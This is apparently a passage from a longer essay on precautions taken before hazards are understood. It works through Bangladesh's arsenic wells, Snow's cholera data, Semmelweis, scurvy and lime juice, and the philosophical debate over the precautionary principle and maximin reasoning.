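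Arsenic occurs naturally in the ground in Bangladesh. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients with skin damage from arsenic in well water. They came from West Bengal, just across the border, and by 1987 he and his colleagues had seen several from Bangladesh. Yet *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* notes that nobody anticipated the same problem in Bangladesh until 1993, despite the similar terrain. In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 samples, and 35% of them exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre. The Survey estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above that limit.

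The skin damage typically takes about ten years to appear, and the cancers take more than twenty. Smith and colleagues cited studies from other countries which suggest that one in ten people who drink water with 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre may eventually die of the resulting cancers. They called the contamination the largest poisoning of a population in history, and urged the authorities to act before every well had been tested.

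Like the live electric fryer in the cook's kitchen, arsenic was a possibility that wasn't on the list. The engineers understood how germs cause disease, and chemists had long known that arsenic was poisonous, but the engineers didn't think to look for it. A trial like LEAP would not have revealed the danger, because a five-year comparison of child health would probably have strongly favoured the wells. A chemical test of the water would have found the arsenic in a day.

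In 1999 the government and its donors began testing about five million wells for arsenic. Workers painted 1.4 million of them red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe, and about a fifth of the population changed where they got their water. Some went back to ponds. Others went to deep wells, which have little arsenic but are often far enough away that families store the water at home, where dirty hands and cups can contaminate it.

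Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, tried to measure how the testing campaign affected children. Arsenic levels vary over very short distances, so one family may have a contaminated well while a neighbour has a clean one, more or less by chance. The researchers compared such families within the same villages before and after the campaign, using records of 12,277 children in 2,862 households in the district of Barisal. If the campaign had made no difference, death rates in the two groups should have continued to follow the same trend.

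Child death rates in households with and without contaminated wells moved together until about 1998 and then separated. After 2000, children in households with contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before the age of five than the comparison would predict. The study's headline figure of 46% is this increase relative to a base rate of 11.1%. The standard error implies a range of about 1.4 to 8.9 points. For deaths in the first year alone, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. But the extra deaths were concentrated among families with no deep well nearby, as one would expect if germs in the replacement water caused them.

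Buchmann and colleagues go further and argue that the shallow wells' protection against germs outweighed the risk from arsenic. If so, abandoning them did more harm than good. Their evidence on adults is weaker. After 2000, adults in households with contaminated wells died at a 27% higher rate than their neighbours, with no such difference before. The researchers attribute this to the change of water. But arsenic could produce the same pattern, because the cancers it causes take decades to appear and many of the wells were less than twenty years old in 2000. In an earlier study of more than 10,000 adults in another district, researchers attributed about a fifth of deaths to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues reply that the low-arsenic wells there happened to be in richer villages. Their own paper had not been peer reviewed, and a 2022 version, *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure*,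 was still a working paper.

The case for moving families straight from a red well to whatever other water they could find looks weak either way. The danger of germs was already known by 1999, since fear of them was the reason for digging the wells. The mistake was to treat the contamination in the wells as if it had replaced that danger. A neighbour's green well would often have avoided both, as one estimate puts 88% of contaminated wells within 100 metres of a clean one, although even a short walk means more carrying and storing of water.

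### Cases chosen because they failed

A fair objection is that these stories are famous because the precautions went wrong. They show that precautions can backfire on a large scale, even with well-meaning experts in charge, which is all that the second premise of the oil-fire argument requires. They don't show how often this happens, because a writer could find these four cases whether one precaution in a thousand backfired or one in three.

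To estimate how often precautions do harm because the danger was misjudged, someone would have to list precautions before knowing how they turned out, such as every preventive treatment that a health service adopted in a given decade, and then follow all of them. Counts of false alarms in regulation don't provide this rate, because a false alarm is a hazard that turned out to be absent or slight, and the measure against it may have done no harm. Trials also find unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* discusses both the restrictions on flecainide and the unexpected results that brought beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, into wide use for heart failure.

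The selection can also hide failures, because people can describe only the backfires that someone detected, and even these were hard to detect. A doctor with twenty patients on flecainide would have seen about one extra death in ten months, among people already at risk of dying. Front sleeping went on for decades, partly because the families who adopted it made it look safer. Other precautions may be doing similar harm now where nobody has compared the people who take them with the people who don't. So the true rate of backfires could be lower or higher than a reader of these cases would guess.

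The peanut advice, the heart drugs and front sleeping all rested on untested theories. That doesn't show that the lack of a test caused the harm, because plenty of successful precautions may have started the same way, and a list of failures leaves them out. The early measures against scurvy and cholera, for instance, should be counted too.

Four failures aren't enough to estimate how often untested precautions backfire. That rate matters because an untested precaution can still be worth taking if it backfires rarely enough, as water was for the cook without a lid.

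## Which precautions worked before the danger was understood?

Several medical precautions from the nineteenth century and earlier seem to have worked before anyone understood the hazard, which would be impossible if the strong claim were true. Like the failures, these are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often precautions succeed, but they show how much people needed to know and what happened when conditions changed.

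### Cleaner water in south London

Cholera causes diarrhoea so violent that it can kill within hours. In 1849 John Snow, a London doctor, argued that people catch it by swallowing something from an earlier patient's body, either off unwashed hands or in drinking water. Most doctors blamed bad air.

In 1849, two companies supplied the same part of south London with water from stretches of the Thames that contained the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company then moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, above the sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping from Battersea. Because the companies had once competed for customers, their pipes ran down the same streets, and next-door neighbours often had different suppliers. Snow, in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), describes 300,000 people, rich and poor, in two groups that differed only in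 their water supply. When cholera returned in 1854, he set out to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died of it.

Some residents didn't know which company supplied their water, so Snow tested it for salt. In the dry weather, sea water had come unusually far up the Thames, and the Battersea water held nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon, compared with about one in the Lambeth water. Snow and an assistant traced the water supply for deaths in the first seven weeks of the epidemic, and the district registrars did so for the rest.

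| Period in 1854 | Deaths per 10,000, Southwark and Vauxhall | Deaths per 10,000, Lambeth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 10.7 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Next three weeks | 36.7 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Last ten weeks | 91.6 | 18.0 | 5 |
| Whole epidemic | 160 | 27 | 6 |

The bottom row includes 623 deaths for which nobody established the water supply. Snow divided these between the companies in the same proportion as the other deaths, which raises both rates but hardly changes the ratio between them. The gap narrowed as the epidemic went on, as would be expected if cholera also spread from person to person inside houses with clean water.

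Poverty doesn't explain the difference. Crowded, dirty districts by the river had few deaths where the Lambeth Company supplied most of the houses, while the fairly genteel district of Clapham, where people drank mostly Battersea water, had many. In 1849, when both companies' water was contaminated with sewage, the districts that the Lambeth Company partly supplied had fared slightly worse than the others.

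Officials at the General Board of Health later compared the companies' lists of houses with the register of deaths and found a smaller difference than Snow had, with 125 deaths per 10,000 for the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and 37 for the Lambeth Company. Snow objected that many houses had no number or an irregular one, and that poor families often gave the registrar the wrong number. Since most of the deaths were in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, most mistakes would move a death from that company to Lambeth. Snow was defending his own work, but he was right that such errors make a real difference look smaller. At the Lambeth death rate, about 3,500 fewer Southwark and Vauxhall customers would have died by Snow's figures, and about 2,300 fewer by the official ones.

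Snow did not know what the poison was; *Causal narratives in public health* dates Robert Koch's isolation of the cholera bacterium to 1884. But Snow had worked out where the poison came from and how it reached people, so a defender of the strong claim could say he knew the hazard accurately enough. The Lambeth Company's customers are harder for the defender to explain. The clean water protected them whatever they believed about cholera, and the company had moved its intake before Snow had these figures.

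### Washing hands in Vienna

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and at first women died of childbed fever at about the same rate in both. An 1852 notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, says that in 1839 the government restricted male medical students to the first clinic and sent female midwifery students to the second. Within a few years the first clinic was much more dangerous. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the second clinic's death rate at around 3 to 4 per cent, and *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* says the first clinic's rate was three times as high. Together these figures imply that about one in ten women died in the first clinic. An official commission blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen.

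Ignaz Semmelweis, who became first assistant in July 1846, looked for differences between the clinics. Women in the second clinic gave birth lying on their sides, so he introduced that position in the first, but the death rate stayed the same. He had also noticed that women who gave birth in the street fell ill less often than those who reached the hospital.

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jacob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. According to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to women in labour. Student midwives did not attend autopsies. In mid-May he made everyone entering the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

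Deaths then "dropped markedly", according to Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran, who graph Semmelweis's figures in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. But *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025) points out that the death rate rose in September, October and November of the same year.

Childbed fever is a bacterial infection, and the bacteria can come from a living patient as easily as from a corpse. Chlorine kills them either way, so the measure worked even though Semmelweis's explanation was too narrow. But the explanation affected where people washed. Semmelweis put the basin at the clinic's entrance, which is the right place if the danger comes from the dissecting room. A basin there does less to stop a doctor from passing an infection from one woman in the ward to the next. That may be why deaths rose in the autumn, though careless washing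 could have had the same effect. A doctor elsewhere who ran a maternity ward and never went near an autopsy could also have read about Semmelweis's particles and wrongly concluded that there was no need to wash.

### Bad air and the London sewers

Snow's opponents also had a theory, and some of their precautions worked. For much of the nineteenth century, most of the medical profession believed that people fell ill by breathing air tainted by sewage, corpses or rotting vegetables, according to *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001). It was a reasonable guess, and *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022) notes that it seemed to explain why disease was so common in the undrained, foul-smelling districts where poor people lived.

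On this theory, cleaning out the sewers was an obvious precaution. Allen (2008), in *Cleansing the City*, quotes a surveyor's report that workers had flushed more than 290 miles of London's sewers by February 1849. They removed about 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, enough to fill roughly two dozen Olympic swimming pools, and sent nearly all of it into the Thames.

The flushing got the smell away from people's houses, but it also put the sewage into a river that water companies used to supply their customers. Cholera had returned to London the previous autumn, and it killed about 14,000 people there in 1849. Nobody can say how many of those deaths the flushing caused, because the new water closets were also emptying into the river. But if Snow was right about how cholera is transmitted, the commission that ordered the flushing helped spread it.

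The same theory later led to one of the century's most admired public works, Joseph Bazalgette's London sewers. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that the episode became known as the Great Stink. *Is the Thames Pernicious?* (1858) records that the engineers planning a new drainage system took it as an axiom that sewage harmed the river. Bazalgette then built large sewers that carried the waste to outfalls east of the city. He meant to get rid of the stench, but the sewers also kept waste away from the stretches of river that supplied drinking water. When he died in 1891, newspapers credited him with saving many lives. It is hard to tell how many, because some water companies had already moved to cleaner sources.

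There was evidence against the theory at the time. *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?* cites a medical report on customs officers who worked on the water. In the four hot months of 1858, they had fewer bowel complaints than the average for the same months of the previous three years, though the river was filthier than ever. *The Thames* (1858) held that even a very dirty river would not spread cholera unless it contained the disease's specific poison.

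People who blamed disease on bad air were right that sewage was dangerous but wrong about how it reached people. This mistake did no harm when they supported Bazalgette's sewers, which removed sewage from both the air and the drinking water. But flushing moved sewage from the air into the drinking water, so there the mistake was serious. Both measures were improvements according to the bad-air theory, so its believers had no way to tell that one was dangerous.

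### Lemon juice and scurvy

Scurvy rots the gums, loosens the teeth and opens sores, and it can kill. Sailors got it on long voyages, when they lived on salt meat and biscuit. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which nobody identified until the twentieth century.

Naval surgeons found a remedy for scurvy long before anyone understood its cause. In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, written some time after 1782, Gillespie wanted the navy to carry preserved lime or lemon juice, which he considered much better than essence of malt or sauerkraut. According to an 1845 review, *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy*, scurvy had almost disappeared from the British navy since 1795 or 1796 but was still common on merchant ships.

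Doctors still couldn't agree on the cause of scurvy. Anderson, in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* (1847), reports that a Dr Christison had cured some cases with milk and credited its casein, and that two other doctors had replied that milk didn't always work. Anderson had just used lemon juice to cure a patient whose scurvy had affected his sight. Others credited the salts and acids in vegetables, but Hart (1894), in *The Hospital Nursing Supplement*, wrote that these alone were not enough to prevent the disease.

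The navy had an effective precaution against scurvy for decades while its doctors still argued about what the disease was. This is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim. Snow had a largely correct account of how cholera spread, and Semmelweis was at least right that doctors' hands spread childbed fever, but nobody had anything close to a correct account of scurvy.

Scurvy also shows how fragile such a success can be. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and storage destroys some of it. Gillespie treated the two fruits as interchangeable, and thought that lime juice from the casks of a captured Dutch ship was little inferior to fresh. By 1900 doctors credited the disappearance of scurvy mostly to a daily dose of lime juice, a belief that *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls "an article of medical faith". A ship's surgeon who believed that acid was the active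 ingredient would expect a sour lime to work as well as a lemon, so he could replace lemons with limes and lose much of the protection without noticing any change in the ration.

If scurvy then broke out, he would have struggled to find out why. The juice might have been weak, the men might not have drunk it, or something else might have been protecting them all along. People also credited other things with curing or preventing scurvy. *Mr. Cameron on Nitre in Scurvy* (1830) describes a convict ship on which a surgeon checked an outbreak with nitre, a salt used in gunpowder. He dissolved it in vinegar, or in vinegar and lemon juice, but the cure was credited to the nitre. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859) describes a polar expedition on HMS *Investigator* that avoided scurvy for two and three-quarter years. The ship's surgeon attributed this to hygiene, including dry decks, flannel underclothes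 and daily sea-bathing. He also recommended keeping the men cheerful and thought a band would be very useful for this.

More than a century after the navy seemed to have solved the problem of scurvy, the planners of Captain Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 were worrying about it again. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (2024) finds that, before the expedition left, the planners discussed scurvy far more than frostbite, snow blindness or hypothermia.

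The surgeons could in principle have detected a weak juice without any theory of scurvy, by testing each new supply on people with no other protection. But scurvy takes a long time to appear, and by the time a crew at sea learned that their juice was weak, they might have had no other supply.

### The road to Larissa

About 2,400 years ago, Plato discussed the difference between being right and knowing why. In his *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates imagines two guides to the city of Larissa. One has walked the road, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Both would get travellers to Larissa, so Meno wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion.

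Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend could move and would run away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions do only good while they last, but they tend to leave us until we fasten them "with causal reasoning". In *Text Analysis Presentation*, Haslanger gives her students a translation that has "an account of the reason why" instead.

Socrates worries that people will lose a true opinion, as doctors did when they gave up the suffocation theory and, with it, Abramson's warning against front sleeping.

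The lime juice problem is slightly different, because there the facts can change while the opinion stays the same. Suppose the second guide knows only that travellers should take the left fork. If a flood washes away the bridge on that road, he will keep sending people left. A guide who knows that travellers should go left because that road leads to the bridge will see that the advice is out of date as soon as he hears about the flood.

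Someone who knew from Snow's account that cholera came from patients' waste could foresee a danger that experience didn't reveal. In Snow's description of the Broad Street pump, a cesspool had been seeping into the well for months while hundreds of people drank the water daily and few fell ill. Anyone judging by experience would have called the water safe. Then someone with cholera used the privy connected to the cesspool, and more than 500 people fell ill within two or three days.

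People can know why a measure works without knowing the whole mechanism. Snow couldn't explain how the poison made people ill. A surgeon choosing between lemons and limes needed to know that the juice works because of some substance other than the acid, that fruits contain different amounts of it, and that it doesn't last indefinitely, but he didn't need to know what vitamin C does in the body. In each case, it was useful to know the parts of the mechanism that a change in conditions might disrupt.

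### Does a cause need a known mechanism?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can establish a cause without evidence of a mechanism. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) holds that researchers rely on both evidence of physical mechanisms and evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect. *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality* (Darby and Williamson) states the thesis more exactly, saying that researchers "normally" need both kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another.

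*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) argues that the *mechanistic stance* is bad methodology. This stance permits a causal conclusion if and only if someone has identified the mechanism behind it. The chapter contrasts it with a *black box stance*, on which epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions from their evidence without worrying about mechanisms.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because Russo and Williamson require less than the mechanistic stance does. They require evidence that some mechanism links the cause to the effect, which researchers can have without knowing every step. Snow had such evidence, since cholera begins in the gut, which suggests that people swallow it. Semmelweis had some from Kolletschka's autopsy. On this reading both cases fit the thesis quite well, even though neither man had identified a bacterium.

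Scurvy fits the thesis less well. The evidence for citrus was that sailors who had it stayed healthy, and the proposed explanations of how it worked were mostly wrong. Supporters of the thesis can reply that it is only meant to hold "normally", or that the navy had a useful practice without having established a cause. The second reply seems right, but by making it, supporters concede the point that matters to a planner, who can decide whether to load the lemons without first settling what causes scurvy.

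The thesis is stronger when there is only poor evidence about what makes a difference. The convict ship's surgeon saw his patients improve after a mixture of remedies, and the *Investigator*'s crew stayed well under a regime that also combined several. Neither surgeon could tell from the outcome alone which part had worked. Knowing the mechanism would have helped, but so would a better comparison. Snow could separate the effects of water and poverty because the two water companies' customers lived side by side, and Semmelweis could compare two clinics in the same hospital.

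Evidence about how many patients die is more useful for choosing a precaution than evidence about the mechanism. Cardiologists knew a good deal about how flecainide acts on the heart, but they didn't know it was killing patients until the trial. Semmelweis's explanation of his patients' deaths was partly wrong, but he had counted the deaths, and fewer patients died after he introduced handwashing.

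These successes therefore generally depended on knowledge of what makes a difference. Somebody had changed the water, the washing or the diet, or found people for whom it had changed, and seen fewer deaths or less disease. Sometimes a measure worked even without this knowledge, as when Bazalgette's sewers protected people from a danger that their sponsors had misidentified. But a comparison applies only to the conditions in which it was made. To judge whether a measure would still work with a different fruit, or after a cholera patient moved in beside the well, people needed to know at least part of the reason it had worked before.

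## How much must be known before a precaution is justified?

Regulators deciding on a pesticide or a new drug rarely have a comparison as good as Snow's. Since the 1980s many governments have adopted the *precautionary principle*, which is roughly the rule that they should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it exists. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date its first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea used it to regulate pollutants. Supporters often cite asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved it, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

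### Two wordings and three parts

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread Conference and drafted a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

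The Rio wording only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for not acting. As Turner and Hartzell point out, a company that takes no precautions still complies, as long as it doesn't give uncertainty as the reason. The Wingspread wording calls for action but doesn't help in finding a precaution that works. Its writers must have thought the strong claim was false, since demanding precautions against a poorly understood danger would be pointless if none could work.

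The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The *damage condition* specifies the harm. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the causal link between an activity and that harm. The *remedy* is what they should then do, which could range from paying for research to banning the activity.

Changing only how much must be known can reverse the verdict on a precaution. Suppose doctors in the last century had adopted a rule to advise parents against a sleeping position if the evidence that it kills babies met a certain standard. The table applies four such standards to the history of front sleeping.

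| Knowledge condition | Front sleeping | Back sleeping | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can describe how it might kill | Met by 1944 (suffocation) | Met by 1958 (choking) | Avoid both |
| Studies comparing babies who died with healthy babies point to it | Met by 1970 | Not met | Avoid the front |
| Babies in this position die significantly more often than babies in all others | Met in 1986 | Not met | Avoid the front |
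| Doctors know the mechanism | Not met | Not met | None |

Parents could have had the right advice sixteen years earlier under the second standard than under the third, and they would still be waiting for it under the fourth. The first standard rules out putting babies to sleep on their fronts or backs. It also rules out their sides, because a baby can roll from its side onto its front.

### Precautions that carry risks of their own

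The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the first row of that table is typical of the principle in its strongest forms. In *Precautions & nature* he calls those forms incoherent. They require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulating and doing nothing can both endanger people, so these forms of the principle forbid every option.

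Manson makes a similar point by comparing the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, if a bare possibility is enough to justify a precaution, another is enough to rule it out.

A defender of precaution can adopt a weaker version, like the Rio wording, but Sunstein calls that trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. His view seems too generous to regulators, since people did use the lack of proof as a reason to wait in the asbestos case and others like it.

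In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel (2015) thinks most replies to the charge of incoherence fail. Some defenders would ignore dangers with too little evidence, but this stops helping once the evidence for a precaution's own harms passes the same threshold. Another defender, Per Sandin, would judge a precaution by the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, even if the practice breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and serious harm out of the decision.

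His own reply is that a precaution must be *proportionate*, by which he means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Planners first decide which harm they want to avoid, then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. They must also avoid any condition so strict that uncertainty leads to endless delay. In the sleeping example, they would reject the first row of the table because it condemns every position and the last because the wait would never end, and adopt the second.

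Under Steel's test, the early data on flecainide's dangers would also have been grounds for a warning. A standard loose enough to justify treating the extra heartbeats would probably have counted against the drug too.

The tube wells in Bangladesh, however, would have passed the consistency test, because nobody had checked them for arsenic. The test compares only the evidence people have, so it favours a remedy whose dangers they haven't looked for. Before relying on the test, planners should ask how hard anyone has looked for harm from the remedy.

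The wells are an example of a *risk trade-off*, in which people reduce one risk and increase another. The new risk may fall on the same people, as it did there, or on others. Turner and Hartzell discuss genetically modified crops, which supporters expect to relieve hunger and opponents expect to damage the environment. The Wingspread wording requires people to protect both human health and the environment, but includes no rule for when the two conflict. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree and warns that prioritizing some risks involves trade-offs that may be implicit.

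These trade-offs are a good reason to compare the risks, but not to assume they are equal. Putting babies to sleep on their backs gives more of them flat heads, but it also saves many lives. Sunstein's argument that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis works only if any risk at all triggers the principle, and most versions require a serious one.

### Preparing for the worst case

Comparing risks normally requires some idea of how likely they are. The *maximin* rule ignores likelihood and favors the action with the least bad worst case. In the burning-pan example, a cook following the rule would smother the fire even if the chance of oil were one in a million. The rule is flawed as a general guide because following it can mean accepting a large loss in the likely case to avoid a slightly larger one in a case that hardly ever happens.

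Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that maximin can also count against a remedy. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save the lake, and the chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The numbers are losses, as before.

| Action | Iron acetate saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 |
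| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under maximin, planners should do nothing, because a dead lake is better than a dead lake with harmful water. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Others prefer to minimise the largest possible regret, which is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so they should add it. Precautionary planners can therefore disagree about the lake even when they accept the same facts and losses.

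The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions: people have no reliable idea of the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and every outcome considered is realistic. The last condition excludes Pascal's vengeful gods. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, so the rule doesn't apply to the lake, which may die whatever anyone does.

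Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it, so the case offers little guidance for harder ones. Gardiner's conditions also require people to know a good deal about the remedy. People can know almost nothing about how likely each hazard is, but they must know that the precaution will prevent the worst outcomes, as they do with a lid but did not with flecainide.

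### Is the principle inconsistent with rational choice?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that no precautionary rule for choosing between actions can be combined with other reasonable rules of choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains and rejects the proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

Peterson calls an outcome *fatal* if it is bad enough to trigger the principle. His precautionary premise is that if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. The fatal outcomes must be equally bad, and likely enough to be worth considering. A second premise, which he calls Archimedes, allows trade-offs. If an act becomes more likely to have a worse nonfatal outcome instead of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly compensates for this. He adds the standard premises that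 people can rank all their options consistently and that they never prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every state.

Suppose one pesticide usually improves the harvest but might kill a thousand people, and another improves it less often but is less likely to kill. By Archimedes, some reduction in the chance of deaths makes the second pesticide exactly as good as the first. But if that reduction is large enough to count, the second is better by the precautionary premise, so the two premises conflict.

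Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many defenders of the principle think it matters most when the list is incomplete, as it was before anyone suspected that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. He also finds the contradiction unsurprising, because the Archimedes condition rules out the idea behind the principle, that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset.

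His last objection is that Peterson's precautionary premise depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first plan could kill the repair team in one way, with a 10% chance, and the second could kill them in ten ways, each with a 3% chance. Applying the premise means comparing 10% with 3% and choosing the second plan, which no sensible defender of precaution would accept because that plan's total risk is 30%.

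In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson replied that he could answer every objection, but Boyer-Kassem was not persuaded. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved similar results without assuming that people can compare every pair of likelihoods or values. One result assumes that if two acts are equally likely to end in catastrophe, neither rules out the other. He concedes that a defender of the principle might reject this assumption, since one of the acts could be better in other ways. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves related results, which he thinks show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

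Boyer-Kassem seems right about the reactor, but the proofs still show that people must choose between giving the avoidance of catastrophe absolute priority and trading small changes in its likelihood for benefits such as better harvests. Most regulators routinely make such trades. This doesn't affect the Rio wording, which restricts the reasons governments may give for delay but doesn't rank their options. Peterson himself accepts that the principle can guide what people believe, or set general limits on how they decide.

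### Counting false alarms

Another common complaint is that the principle leads regulators to chase dangers that don't exist. For its first collection of case studies, in 2001, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and found none of them suitable. All the cases in that volume were about early warnings that people had ignored. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner took up the subject of unnecessary precautions in the agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

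Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 cases and examined the evidence for each. Dialogue Earth reports that only four were false alarms, while about a third involved scientific evidence of a real risk. In other cases, scientists still disagreed or regulators had never acted. Hansen and Tickner also set aside cases in which critics had defined the risk too narrowly or the measure had replaced one risk with another.

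Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms held up, but this low rate doesn't measure how often precautions are unnecessary. The definition was also strict. A critic writing for Cambridge Network points out that a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists had high confidence that the risk was low. That is a reasonable way to avoid judging cases too early, but some of the undecided cases could still turn out to be false alarms.

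The review's omission of trade-offs matters more here. The arsenic in Bangladesh's wells was real, so the campaign to paint contaminated wells red wouldn't count as a false alarm even if it killed more children than it saved. The review is fairly good evidence that critics often call real dangers imaginary, but it offers little evidence about how often regulators choose a harmful remedy for a real danger.

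### Evidence for the danger and evidence for the remedy

The evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on how bad the danger is. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this rule when they investigate many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack.

Price illustrates the rule with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1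 in 100. For comparison, Price puts the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights at about 1 in 10 million.

Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. He argues that, with all of humanity at stake, even 1 in 10 million is a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, and that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure that the danger was imaginary. He doesn't claim that a catastrophe is coming. His argument seems right if the question is whether to keep studying a danger, because the effort of studying it is small compared with the possible loss.

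The size of a possible disaster is a much weaker argument for any particular remedy. Suppose a disaster would do a million times as much harm as a measure costs. If the measure is certain to prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000,000. If it works only 1 time in 10, the chance has to be above 1 in 100,000. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally large disaster, the chance of the original disaster has to be above about 1 in 100. The harm is the same size in each case, but what people know about the measure has raised the required chance ten-thousandfold.

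In the lake example, with the losses in the table, adding iron acetate gives the lower expected loss only if it has more than a 42% chance of saving the lake. Proof that the lake is dying wouldn't be enough to justify adding the chemical, because the lake might be dying of something the chemical can't cure.

Turner and Hartzell see a tension within the principle. The less evidence people need before the principle applies, the less they will know about which remedy works. They are right if a single standard has to govern both the decision to look for a remedy and the decision to adopt one, but the standards can differ. A weak sign of a serious danger can justify looking for a remedy, while each remedy has to meet a standard that depends on its cost and on what it might do if people have misunderstood the danger.

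Some remedies need little knowledge of the danger. Toxicologists often set an exposure limit for people by dividing a level that is acceptable in animals by 100. This margin allows for uncertainty about how the poison affects people, as long as less of it is safer. Giving up an activity can also protect people who don't know how it does harm, though they lose its benefits and have to find an alternative, as the families with red wells did.

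Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, adds that a good remedy should also produce evidence about the danger and about which remedies work. The more likely a remedy is to produce such evidence, the weaker the evidence he would require before using it. The launch delay that *Challenger*'s engineers asked for was close to this kind of remedy. It would have avoided the cold that worried them and given them time to study the seals, and they could recommend it without knowing how to build better ones.

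## How are dangers found in advance, and what protects against those that are missed?

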